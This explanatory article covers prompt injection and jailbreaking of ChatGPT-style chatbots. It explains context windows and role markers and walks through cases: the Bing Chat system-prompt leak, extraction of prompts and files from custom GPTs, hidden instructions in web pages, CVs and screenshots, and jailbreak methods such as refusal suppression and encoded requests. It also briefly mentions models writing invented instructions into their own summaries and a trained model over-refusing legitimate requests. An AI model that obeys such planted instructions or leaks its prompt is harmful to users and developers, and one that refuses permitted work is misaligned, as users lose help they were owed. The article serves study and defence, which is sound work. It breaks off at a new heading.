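# Prompt injection attacks on ChatGPT-style systems: overriding restrictions, corrupting summaries and inserting malicious links

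## How a chatbot mixes instructions with the text it reads

ChatGPT and similar chatbots answer questions, summarise documents and, increasingly, carry out tasks. Companies build them on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of writing to predict how a given text continues. A chatbot receives both its instructions and the material it has to work on as text in the same input. Prompt injection exploits this design with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer.

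For example, someone planning a weekend away might give a chatbot the address of a hotel's web page and ask for a five-line summary. The page describes the rooms, lists a price of €140 a night and a cancellation policy, and ends with reviews by past guests. To write the summary, the chatbot has to process text by several people who have never met, some of whom don't know that a chatbot will ever read their words.

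### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a plausible next token. Software adds that token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The reply grows this way until the model produces a special token that means "stop".

Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that all models of this type "continue a sequence of tokens", whether or not they were trained for chat. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples laid out as conversations, so that it learns to continue a transcript by writing the assistant's next reply.

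The chat window hides most of what the model receives. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) contrasts the conversation on the screen, which has distinct turns, with the model's input, which is one continuous string. The string holds the developer's rules, the user's messages, the contents of fetched pages, and the model's own earlier replies and reasoning. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other information. If the software deletes an earlier turn from the string, the model has no record of it.

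This single stretch of text, everything a model reads before it answers, is called the context window, and it has a maximum length. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) notes that some ChatGPT conversations exceed this limit. The software then drops part of the history but prioritises keeping the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts the model can still read.

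### What enters the window when the user asks about the hotel

OpenAI (2025) has also published the input format of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. The guide includes a complete sequence for a question that needs an outside tool, so it is possible to see how the pieces line up. A hotel request in roughly that format would look like this:

| Order | Text in the context window | Who wrote it | Does the user normally see it? |
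|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General settings: the model's identity, the date, the available tools | The model's maker | No |
| 2 | The system prompt, for example a rule to discuss only travel and keep answers short | The developer | No |
| 3 | The request for a summary, with the page's address | The user | Yes |
| 4 | A command telling the browsing tool to open the page | The model | Sometimes |
| 5 | The text of the page: rooms, price, cancellation policy, reviews | The hotel and its guests | Not in the chat |
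| 6 | The summary | The model | Yes |

The system prompt is the developer's set of instructions, which stands ahead of the conversation and which the user does not normally see. (The naming is untidy. In OpenAI's format these instructions go into a "developer message", while the "system message" holds the general settings of the first row. Most people mean the developer's instructions when they talk about a system prompt.)

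The fourth and fifth rows need explaining because a language model can only produce text and cannot open a web page. To get a page, it writes a short command in an agreed format. The application recognises the command, stops the model, fetches the page, adds its text to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the whole sequence from the beginning. By the time the model starts on the summary, the developer's rules, the user's request and the guests' reviews are all in one sequence. The software developer Simon Willison describes the general case similarly in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), writing that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

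The text in the fifth row may also differ from what a person would see on the same page. Chatbots often receive a web page through an extractor, a program that keeps the words but ignores most of the styling that tells a browser how to display them. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions, five of them invisible to an ordinary visitor. Four of the six reached the model, mixed in with the collection days and looking no different from them. This was one person's test of his own system, but the cause is ordinary enough to expect similar results in other systems. A user who looks over the hotel page in a browser may therefore not see everything the chatbot will process.

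### Role markers are learned cues

Role markers give the sequence some structure. These are special tokens that show where each message begins and ends and what kind of source it came from. Software, usually run by the model's provider, inserts them before the text reaches the model. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) and tool (the output of programs such as a browser). In the hotel example, a user marker precedes the request and a tool marker precedes the page.

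These role markers are just another part of the model's input, and they work because the model learned from many fine-tuning examples to respond to them in a certain way. Different models use different markers. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model that use incompatible markers. A model's performance drops drastically when it is given the wrong markers. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

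When a program tries to open a confidential file, the operating system enforces a barrier: it checks permissions and can refuse access, regardless of the wording inside the file. Role markers put no such check between the hotel page and the summary. The page's tokens enter the same calculation as the system prompt's tokens. They must, because a summary that the page could not influence would be useless.

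Developers can train the model to give each role a different weight. OpenAI ranks the roles of gpt-oss, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool when instructions conflict. The October 2025 Model Spec is stricter about outside material. It gives file attachments, quoted passages and tool output no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. If a guest's review tells the reader to recommend the hotel, the model should treat that sentence as a fact about the review and not act on it.

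OpenAI states in the same document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. It also warns developers that if they paste untrusted text into a message without formatting that sets it apart, the model can find it extremely difficult to distinguish malicious instructions in that text from the developer's own. Markers do not fully solve this problem. Ye and colleagues built a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to identify which role the model is assigning to a stretch of text. They found that when the marker indicates one role and the writing style suggests another, the model tends to assign the role suggested by the style.

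Even with better markers, a flat rule of "never obey fetched text" would break useful products, because users sometimes want a chatbot to follow instructions it finds in a document. The Model Spec's example is a coding assistant, which should normally follow the instructions that programmers leave in a project's README file, even though that file arrives as tool output. Under the Spec, the model should weigh how relevant an instruction is to the task, how trustworthy its source is and how much damage it could do. Training can make good judgments more likely but cannot guarantee them.

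### From Markdown to the screen

The model's output is also a stream of tokens, and the application controls how it is used. In the gpt-oss format, the model labels its output by channel. One channel carries its reasoning, another carries most commands to tools, and a third, called "final", carries the text for the user. The application is supposed to hide the reasoning and display the final text.

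That text usually contains Markdown, a simple markup that a chat interface turns into links, images and headings. A hash sign at the start of a line produces a heading, and double asterisks around a phrase make it bold. For a link, the model writes the visible words in square brackets, followed by the web address in parentheses.

For the hotel, the model might write the hotel's name after a hash sign, the price between asterisks, and a link with the visible words "Book a room". The interface converts these into a large heading, a bold €140 and three clickable words before the user sees them. The link's address is hidden, and most people will not check it. The model may have copied the address from the hotel's own booking button or from a stranger's review, and the link would look the same in both cases.

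Images use nearly the same notation as links, but they load without the click that a link needs, which matters for security. As soon as the reply appears, the user's browser requests the image from whatever address the model wrote, unless the developer has restricted which images the interface may load.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example in which a fetched web page contains an instruction to put a particular link in the reply, and the correct response leaves the link out. OpenAI comments that the instruction might be an attempt to send the user to a malicious website, and that a more complex instruction might be an attempt to extract the user's information.

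### More text, more powers

The earliest chatbots of this type handled little outside text. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) contrasts their conversations, which were between one user and one AI, with those in current products, which may include content from many sources. Each new feature has given the model another source of text or a new ability, and often both.

File upload works like the browsing case already described. When the user attaches the hotel's brochure, the application puts its text into the context window, including pages the user never read. If the user links an email account so that the chatbot can find the booking confirmation, the model also gains access to private correspondence. It may take in messages from strangers too, since anyone who knows the user's address can send one.

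Memory carries information from one conversation to another. The application stores a note, such as one saying that the user travels with a dog, and inserts it into the context window in later conversations. The note is added as text in the sequence and doesn't change the model's internal settings. It can remain for months after the original conversation, and by then the user may have forgotten it. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Model Spec has a new subsection on context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the subsection explains how memories and earlier conversations should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants.

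An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as browsing, sending email or editing files. If the user asked it to book the hotel as well as describe it, an agent would open the page, compare dates with the user's calendar, fill in the form and perhaps email the travelling companion. It uses the same loop as the hotel summary, in which the model writes a command, the application carries it out and appends the result, and the model runs again. After many rounds, much of the window may consist of text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. Mistakes also matter more, because some of these actions, like sending an email, are hard or impossible to undo. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across whichever apps the user has connected.

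### Who controls what

Besides the model, four kinds of participant contribute text to a chatbot conversation, including the company that makes the model, application developers and users. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI describes its role as writing the Spec, setting boundaries and training models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the boundaries and the developer's application.

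The developer is whoever builds a product on the model. Developers write the system prompt, choose the tools, decide how the interface displays links and images, and choose which messages to send to the model and in what order. Providers such as OpenAI normally add the role markers automatically, as Ye and colleagues point out, but a developer who builds the software to run an open model like gpt-oss has to handle them. OpenAI may also insert system messages that the developer doesn't know about. In ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the developer and the model maker, although outsiders can build extensions for it.

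Users write the request, choose which files to upload and which accounts to connect, and decide whether to click a link or approve an action. They do not normally see the system prompt, and if they look at the hotel page at all, they see only what a browser displays.

Third-party authors are people whose text enters the context window although they take no part in the conversation, such as the hotel's web designer, the guests who left reviews, or the sender of an email. They control only their own text. Nearly all of them write for human readers and mean no harm.

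An attacker is anyone who uses one of these positions to make the model act against somebody else's instructions. The attacker can be the user, typing into the chat to get round the developer's rules, or a third-party author, in which case the user is often the victim. OpenAI gives an example similar to the hotel page, in which someone hides instructions in a comment or review on a travel listing, hoping that the chatbot will recommend the wrong place or give away the user's credit card details. The attacker can do this through the review form, without access to the user's account, the chatbot's software or the hotel's server.

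## What prompt injection is and what it is not

In September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Riley Goodside posted an experiment on Twitter using OpenAI's language model GPT-3. His prompt asked the model to translate some English text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and write a fixed phrase instead. GPT-3 wrote the phrase. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must go on translating.

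Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" for this. Developers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed, and SQL injection, an older attack on databases, exploits the same habit. Willison's post is dated 12 September 2022, though some chronologies put the naming in November. He published an explainer in November 2023. The post describes Goodside's tweet as a day old, but the AI Incident Database's copy of the post also dates the tweet 12 September, perhaps because of time zones.

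Neither man was the first to notice the problem. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) describes the company's private report to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) attributes the report to Jon Cefalu. Ten days after the report, a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were vulnerable to "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) now credits that user with coining the term four months before he did.

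### A definition in three parts

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) formally defined the attack in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. A task consists of an instruction *s* and some data *x*. The application joins them end to end, written *s* ⊕ *x*, and sends the result to a model *f*, which returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*). In the hotel example, *s* is the request for a summary and *x* is the text of the page. The attacker cannot change *s*, and may not know what it says, but can replace *x* with an altered version *x′*. The attack succeeds if *f*(*s* ⊕ *x′*) carries out a task that the attacker chose. The change in the output can be tiny, since a spammer attacking a spam filter only needs the answer "non-spam" instead of "spam".

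This formula leaves out who is entitled to give the model instructions. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) object in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that some instructions in data are legitimate, like those in a project's README file. In their example, the same command to delete a particular file is routine if the user has asked an agent to clean up a folder, but an attack if it comes from a stranger's document. A filter that checks only the wording must either block both commands or allow both.

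Prompt injection occurs when a model working on a task set by its user or developer follows instructions in its context window from someone who has no authority over that task, changing its behaviour in that person's favour. If the model reads the text and carries on with its task, someone has attempted an injection and failed.

Authority here is specific to a decision. A hotel guest may decide what his own review says, but not which hotel the chatbot recommends. The guest also cannot open the user's mailbox, but a chatbot connected to that mailbox can. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone without its powers tricks it into using them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) takes this view of prompt injection, in which the severity of an attack grows with the authority the model holds at that moment.

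The requirement that somebody benefits excludes accidents. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a collection of Willison's posts, describes a demonstration chatbot that searched his software's documentation before answering. Asked about the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a witty gerbil. The search had found a release note containing a sample command for making a model play a gerbil, and the chatbot's model had followed it. Willison called this an "accidental indirect prompt injection", since the mechanism was the same as in an attack but there was no attacker.

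He has since used the term for an even odder case. In September 2026, in one of his *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, he discussed models that OpenAI had found adding invented instructions to summaries of their own work during training. These instructions had no outside author, and OpenAI observed no change in behaviour from them in the run it described.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is the person typing into the chat. A hotel chain might restrict its chatbot to questions about travel, and a visitor might get it to write his school essay. The hotel chain then pays for the essay and may be embarrassed by it. Although the visitor is an authorised user, Siu and colleagues count this as an attack because his request conflicts with the task set in the system prompt, which has a higher level of privilege.

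In indirect injection, a third party writes the planted instruction and the user is usually the victim. Siu and colleagues count an attack as indirect injection only if the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) credits the term to Kai Greshake, whose 2023 work included attacks on Bing Chat.

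The two kinds call for different responses. A chatbot loses nothing by refusing a user who attacks it. But if a stranger has planted an instruction in the hotel page, the user's request is still legitimate, and a refusal stops the attacker but leaves the user without a summary. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) therefore treats blanket refusal as a separate kind of failure, even though it lowers the attack success rate.

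Writers don't agree on what the term covers. That paper uses "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind and groups direct injection with jailbreaking. OpenAI also describes prompt injection as involving a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. By that definition, Goodside's experiment would count only if someone else had supplied the text for translation. Willison uses the term for both kinds, because an application can combine its instructions with untrusted text from anyone.

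### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its makers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out, and needs no web page or third party.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works. Using a sentimental role-play to get forbidden chemistry information out of a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction from a developer or another user to override. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, because the shop's instructions forbid it but the model's safety training does not.

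In a March 2024 post, Willison argued that confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking leads companies to buy the wrong protection. A filter trained on known jailbreaks might catch a role-play prompt but still pass an email asking a digital assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. The email contains nothing offensive, and the same request would be ordinary if the user had typed it. Willison had also seen people who dislike content restrictions dismiss prompt injection as a censorship issue. The danger is that a stranger's email could make their assistant send out their password resets.

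Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Makers train some safety rules into the model and write others into the system prompt. Willison gives the example of ChatGPT's image generator, which at the time relied on written instructions for many of its restrictions on pictures. Anyone who persuaded the model to ignore those restrictions both overrode a developer's instructions and evaded a safety measure. Jailbreaking techniques can also disable a second model that a developer has set up to screen for injections.

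According to the security company Pillar Security, both OWASP's list of the top risks in language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Sander Schulhoff, who runs Learn Prompting and the HackAPrompt contest, long held a similar view. He recalls finding no agreed definitions when he wrote his paper on the contest, and says a public discussion with Willison, Goodside and Greshake, among others, changed his mind.

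In his revised account, a jailbreak involves no developer instructions at all. This seems too strict for ChatGPT, where a user's jailbreak normally shares the context window with a system prompt. A more useful test is whether the attack overcame the model's training or somebody's instructions. This distinction also affects how to read statistics, since a success rate for "prompt injection" may include requests for forbidden content in one publication and cover only planted emails in another.

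### Phishing, poisoned training data and hallucination

OpenAI describes prompt injection as a type of social engineering and compares it with phishing, in which a criminal tricks a person into giving away passwords or money. A user can read a phishing email and become suspicious, but may never see an instruction that an attacker has planted for the model to follow. An attacker can also combine the two, for example by planting an instruction in a hotel review that makes the chatbot offer the user a link to a fake booking page.

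Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker slips material into the training data to try to change the model itself. Liu and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the model is intact, and Siu and colleagues consider only attackers who act while the system is running. A planted instruction can affect only conversations whose context window contains it or something derived from it, whereas a poisoned model can misbehave in conversations with people who never encountered the attacker's text. "Memory poisoning" is a confusing name for a type of injection in which the attacker plants a note in the chatbot's stored memory without changing the model.

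A hallucination is a false statement that the model generates without anyone having planted it. If a summary gives the price of a hotel room as €120 when the page says €140, the model may have made a mistake, or a planted instruction may have told it to write the lower figure. Finding out which happened requires inspecting the text the model received and, ideally, repeating the request with the suspicious passage removed. A single comparison proves little, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

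### Four hard cases

Suppose the user copies the reviews from the hotel page and pastes them into the chat, and one of them contains a planted instruction. The software treats the instruction as part of the user's message and puts a user marker in front of it. This is still indirect injection, because a stranger wrote the instruction and the user is the one it could harm. Classifying the attack by its route into the context window would make it direct injection, with the user attacking himself.

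In October 2025, the security team at Brave, a browser company, demonstrated an attack of this kind on Comet, an AI browser that accepts pasted screenshots. Willison reported that a screenshot contained instructions in text too faint for a human to notice. The assistant followed them, looked up the user's email address and sent it to another website. Users can authorise instructions that someone else wrote, for instance by pasting in a recipe and asking the chatbot to follow it, but they cannot authorise text they cannot see. A defence that treats everything in the user's message as trusted will miss such attacks. Willison had made the same objection a month earlier to a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models fetch web pages. The tool accepted any address that had appeared in a user message, and many applications paste outside text into those messages.

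A page that contains lies but no instructions is harder to classify. If the hotel falsely says that its pool is heated and the chatbot repeats this, the chatbot has still done its job, because the user asked what the page says. The claim is misinformation rather than injection, and exposing it takes independent evidence. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) agree about such cases but count some other lies as injections, depending on whether the source has authority over the decision that its text is meant to influence.

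In one case, an agent is settling a dispute over a damaged purchase, and the user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The authorised total in the record is $899.99, but the buyer claims in the evidence that it is $1,074.99. The claim contains no instruction, but if the agent believes it, the buyer has determined an amount that the user wanted taken from the record. By contrast, if the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a false story about the damage would be ordinary misinformation.

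Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, also reject the usual description of injection as instructions hidden in data. They imagine an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay only if the approval is real. A system that ignored every such statement would not be fooled by false approvals, but it would also ignore real ones.

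Other authors use the term more narrowly. Liu and colleagues require the attacker to inject an instruction, with or without data. In August 2026 Willison accepted a reader's correction to his account of an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent had run an attacker's file without the model following any planted instruction, so Willison renamed the attack a "confused environment attack". The buyer's false total also falls just outside the three-part definition, because the agent is still doing what the user asked, but with incorrect information about the amount.

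The narrow usage is clearer, but a defence built around it can miss some attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested 90 cases on five models, all behind the current best, with attacks that sought the same harmful result by different means. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate to 2.4% of runs for attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue, but attacks that made false claims about the current state of affairs, such as the buyer's total, still succeeded in 12.1%. Authority is harder to judge than wording, though. Two people independently checked 111 draft cases and agreed 98.2% of the time on whether accepting the text would cause the specified harm, but only 84.7% of the time on whether the user's request had settled the disputed decision against the attacker.

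A site owner who openly asks AI tools not to summarise a page presents almost the opposite problem. The notice literally fits the definition of prompt injection, because it is an instruction from someone with no authority over the user's chatbot, and a chatbot that obeyed it would be acting in the owner's favour. Yet the owner hides nothing and has a reasonable claim to some say in how others use the page. The extent of that claim depends on law and custom and cannot be determined by analysing the text.

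Much depends on what the chatbot tells the user. It can report the notice and ask whether to go on, which fits OpenAI's rule that instructions in a fetched page count as information. ChatGPT already asks for approval before visiting certain links, especially on websites whose owners have asked OpenAI not to index them, though it does so to keep users away from untrusted sites. If the chatbot silently obeyed the notice and told the user that the page was empty, the page's owner would have taken control of the answer. A notice in plain view would still be little help to the user, since people ask for summaries so that they don't have to read the page.

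The job applicant who hides a message to a screening model is the clearest of the four cases. In Liu and colleagues' running example, an employer's software uses a model to check whether an applicant has at least three years' experience with PyTorch, a programming library. The applicant adds an instruction to answer yes, in white letters on a white background, so that the model receives it but a human reader doesn't see it. This is an injection because the employer set the task and the applicant, who has no authority over the verdict, changes it in his favour. It would still be an injection if the text were visible.

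Hidden text is not always injection, either. If the white letters only add three invented years of experience, the applicant has lied on his CV, but the employer chose to ask him about his career. Whether hidden praise counts as injection depends on the definition. A line calling him an outstanding candidate contains no instruction, so it is not an injection under Liu and colleagues' test. It can count as one under Zhang and colleagues' authority test, because the employer wanted the model to assess the candidates by the employer's criteria and the applicant has supplied the assessment himself.

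The applicant uploads the file, but he is a third party because the employer is using the model. The employer may hire the wrong person as a result, and the better-qualified applicants who lose the job have no part in the conversation.

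## Overriding a chatbot's restrictions

A restriction keeps a chatbot from giving an answer that its underlying model could produce. If the hotel from the earlier example had its own chatbot, the developer might instruct it in the system prompt to discuss only travel. The model's maker would also have trained the model to refuse some requests in any product, such as requests for help making a weapon. Either company might also run a filter, a separate program that blocks the user's message or the model's reply if it detects something forbidden.

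A rule in the system prompt is easy to write and change, but it is only text in the context window. It works as long as the model gives it more weight than what the user types, and the model can copy it into a reply. A refusal learned in training isn't written in the context window, so there is no text for a user to contradict or extract. It fails when a request looks unlike those in the safety training, or when a prompt triggers another trained habit that conflicts with it. Fixing it takes more training.

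A filter runs separately from the model, so it can still block a reply after an attack has overridden the model's restrictions. Filters typically fail by not detecting something they should block. OpenAI runs several AI-powered monitors alongside its safety training, partly because it can update them quickly when it discovers a new attack.

Some restrictions are defaults that users can override. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, the company gives every policy and instruction a level of authority. Neither users nor developers may override the hard rules, but a user can set aside a lower-level policy against abuse by asking the chatbot to "roast" them.

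### Hijacking and leaking GPT-3

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) measured how easily a user could override a developer's instructions to GPT-3. It was published two months after Willison named the attack and two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Perez and Ribeiro studied goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes the model drop the developer's task and print a phrase of the attacker's choice, and prompt leaking, in which the attacker makes it reveal the developer's instructions.

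"Ignore Previous Prompt" tested injection attacks on 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications. A program assembled the injections from interchangeable parts, so the researchers could vary one part at a time, such as the wording of the command or the separator before it, and compare five versions of GPT-3.

In their main comparison, Perez and Ribeiro hijacked text-davinci-002, the newest of the five models, in 58.6% of attempts. The rate was 13.8% for text-ada-001, the smallest, and between 23% and 31% for the other three. They concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable, although this rests largely on the result for the newest model. A plausible reason is that models that are better at following instructions also follow an attacker's instructions more readily.

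Success also depended on the attacker's phrase. Hijacking succeeded in 70.0% of attempts when the phrase was harmless, compared with 58.6% and 49.3% for two hostile ones. The harmless phrase broke only the developer's rule, whereas training may also have made the model less likely to produce the hostile ones.

Prompt leaking was harder, succeeding in 2.9% to 23.6% of attempts depending on how the attacker worded the request. All these rates are out of date because GPT-3 received the developer's instructions and the user's text as a single string, without the role markers that later chat models learned to use.

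### The Bing Chat leak

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The next day, Stanford University student Kevin Liu got the chatbot to print its system prompt. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) describes a simple direct injection.

The prompt gave the chatbot the codename Sydney and barred it from disclosing that name. It also required the chatbot to decline user requests to see or change its rules, because they were "confidential and permanent" (Willison, 2023).

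A chatbot that prints its own instructions might be making them up. That Thursday, however, another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by a different method, posing as an OpenAI developer, which would be unlikely if the chatbot had invented the text. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge on 14 February that the list was genuine. Its spokesperson called it part of "an evolving list of controls", so the rules could change.

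By Friday, Liu's original message had stopped working. He told Ars Technica he would be surprised if Microsoft had done more than adjust a content filter, and soon afterwards he extracted the prompt again using a different method. If his guess was right, the fix had blocked one form of the request without making the model any less likely to reveal its instructions.

The leak of Sydney's rules was embarrassing rather than dangerous. But a system prompt can also contain a password, an internal policy or details of the tools connected to the model. According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), such privileged information is what makes a leak valuable to an attacker.

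### More than 200 custom GPTs

In November 2023 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users build their own versions of the chatbot, called custom GPTs, by writing instructions and uploading files. For *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) attacked 216 of them that month, choosing 16 made by OpenAI and 200 by other people from an online directory. They tried to extract the system prompt from every GPT and the uploaded files from those that had any.

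Because replies vary, the researchers tried each attack up to three times and counted it as a success if any attempt produced the information. Sometimes the first attempt revealed only the beginning of the prompt and another revealed the rest. Allowing retries is realistic, since a real attacker can also try again, but it gives higher success rates than a single attempt would.

The researchers extracted the system prompts of 210 of the 216 GPTs (97.2%). They succeeded with all 120 GPTs that had a code interpreter, a tool that lets the chatbot run small programs, and with 90 of the 96 without one. They also report a 100% success rate for stealing files, but they tested this on only 24 GPTs. Some of the extracted prompts contained an instruction not to reveal them.

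To test whether a better-written instruction would help, four of the researchers with red-teaming experience attacked four test GPTs that carried defensive text. Two of the GPTs were meant to protect a system prompt and two a file, and one in each pair had a code interpreter. Each expert had ten tries per GPT. The paper's summary says the experts got past the defence in all cases, but its detailed results show 13 successes out of 16. Three of the four experts failed to extract the system prompt from the GPT without a code interpreter, and the fourth needed nine tries. Careful wording combined with fewer tools made the attack more laborious, but at least one expert succeeded against each GPT.

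*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* cites a 2025 study in which Ogundoyin and colleagues examined 14,904 custom GPTs and found 92.2% of them vulnerable to prompt extraction. The safest approach for developers is to assume that users can read the system prompt and to keep passwords out of it.

### Why trained refusals fail

None of these attacks had to overcome much safety training, because a model's maker has little reason to train it never to recite a hotel's house rules. Jailbreaks do have to overcome safety training, and the best-known explanation of how they do it is in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two ways such training fails.

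"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" identifies competing objectives as one reason these attacks succeed. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these aims can conflict. One class of attack adds harmless-looking demands about the form of the reply, chosen so that a refusal would violate them. The model has learned to obey harmless demands, so it begins the reply cooperatively. A sudden refusal would then be an unlikely continuation, given the text on which the model first trained.

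The second is mismatched generalisation. A model is trained on a very wide range of text, but its safety training covers a much smaller one. It may therefore be able to process requests in an obscure encoding, an unusual format or disguised vocabulary without having been trained to refuse them.

Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design new attacks, which tests the ideas better than explaining old attacks does. They tried 30 methods, including controls, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from the two companies' own red-teaming. Without any attack, GPT-4 gave a prohibited answer to 3% of the requests and Claude to none. The best method, which combined several simple ones, raised this to 94% for GPT-4, and another combination raised it to 84% for Claude. For each request, at least one method worked on each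 model.

The researchers then tried the three best attacks on 317 further requests that they had not looked at while designing them. At least one of the three attacks succeeded on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. They counted any reply on the forbidden topic as a success without checking its accuracy, so the figures measure how often the models failed to refuse rather than how often they gave criminals useful help.

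An attack that forbade the usual forms of refusal worked on 25% of the 32 requests to GPT-4, but a control with the same rules reversed worked on none. Encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and only 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand them. GPT-4, the more capable model, was easier to attack this way because it could read more kinds of text.

For this reason Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem. New abilities give safety training more to cover, and the conflict between objectives comes from how developers train models, not from the models' size. A filter built on a weaker model may also be unable to read a disguised request that the chatbot understands, so the researchers argued that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

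Training against known attacks helped only partly. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, and the researchers cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. But it also refused a harmless control request presented as role-play, and other kinds of attack still worked on it. All three models are now long out of date. Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because the companies had not disclosed how they trained the models. Researchers still use the idea, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist one at a time.

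### How much of this applies to injection

*Jailbroken* is about requests that a model has learned to refuse. Many injections contain only instructions for ordinary tasks, so even flawless safety training would not stop them.

Competing objectives partly explain these attacks. In a jailbreak, the objective of following instructions conflicts with the objective of avoiding harm. In an injection, the conflict is often within the first objective, because the model has learned to follow instructions, and the system prompt and the attacker's text contain different ones. Bing Chat had to disregard either its confidentiality rule or Liu's request, and making the model more helpful or more harmless would not determine which it should follow.

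Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that language models lack a ranking of who may give them orders. They compare a model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. Developers can train a model to respect a ranking, but this training is also open to mismatched generalisation, in which it fails to carry over to situations it did not cover.

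### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace and colleagues ranked the developer's system message above the user's messages, and both above the output of tools such as web browsers. A model that ignored everyone except the developer would be useless, so they distinguished between aligned and misaligned instructions. If a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, a user's request to speak Spanish is aligned and the model should comply. An attempt to turn the chatbot into a gardening assistant is misaligned. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can carry on with its task, and refuse if it can't.

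The researchers created examples of aligned instructions by splitting a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placing them at different levels of the ranking. They trained the model to answer as though the whole request had come from the top level. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranking text.

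To make the attacks in the web-browsing examples realistic, the researchers trained a second model to write injections that confused the first. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. They then inserted these injections into search results and trained the first model to give its original answer anyway. They treated every instruction as misaligned if it appeared on a web page or in text that a developer had asked the model to summarise or translate.

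The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version that had received similar training without the ranking examples. Resistance improved on all the main tests, with the largest gain, 63%, against attempts to extract the system prompt. It also improved by up to 34% against jailbreaks, password extraction and injections through tools other than browsers, all of which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training. Training worked much better than just explaining the ranking in the system prompt.

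However, the model wrongly refused or ignored some legitimate requests. On most tests it followed harmless instructions nearly as well as the comparison model, but it did worse on a test of innocent questions about the system prompt, such as whether the chatbot had a browser, and on a test of permitted requests worded like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues had designed both tests to provoke such errors and expected little effect in normal use. They also wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

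### The 2026 version

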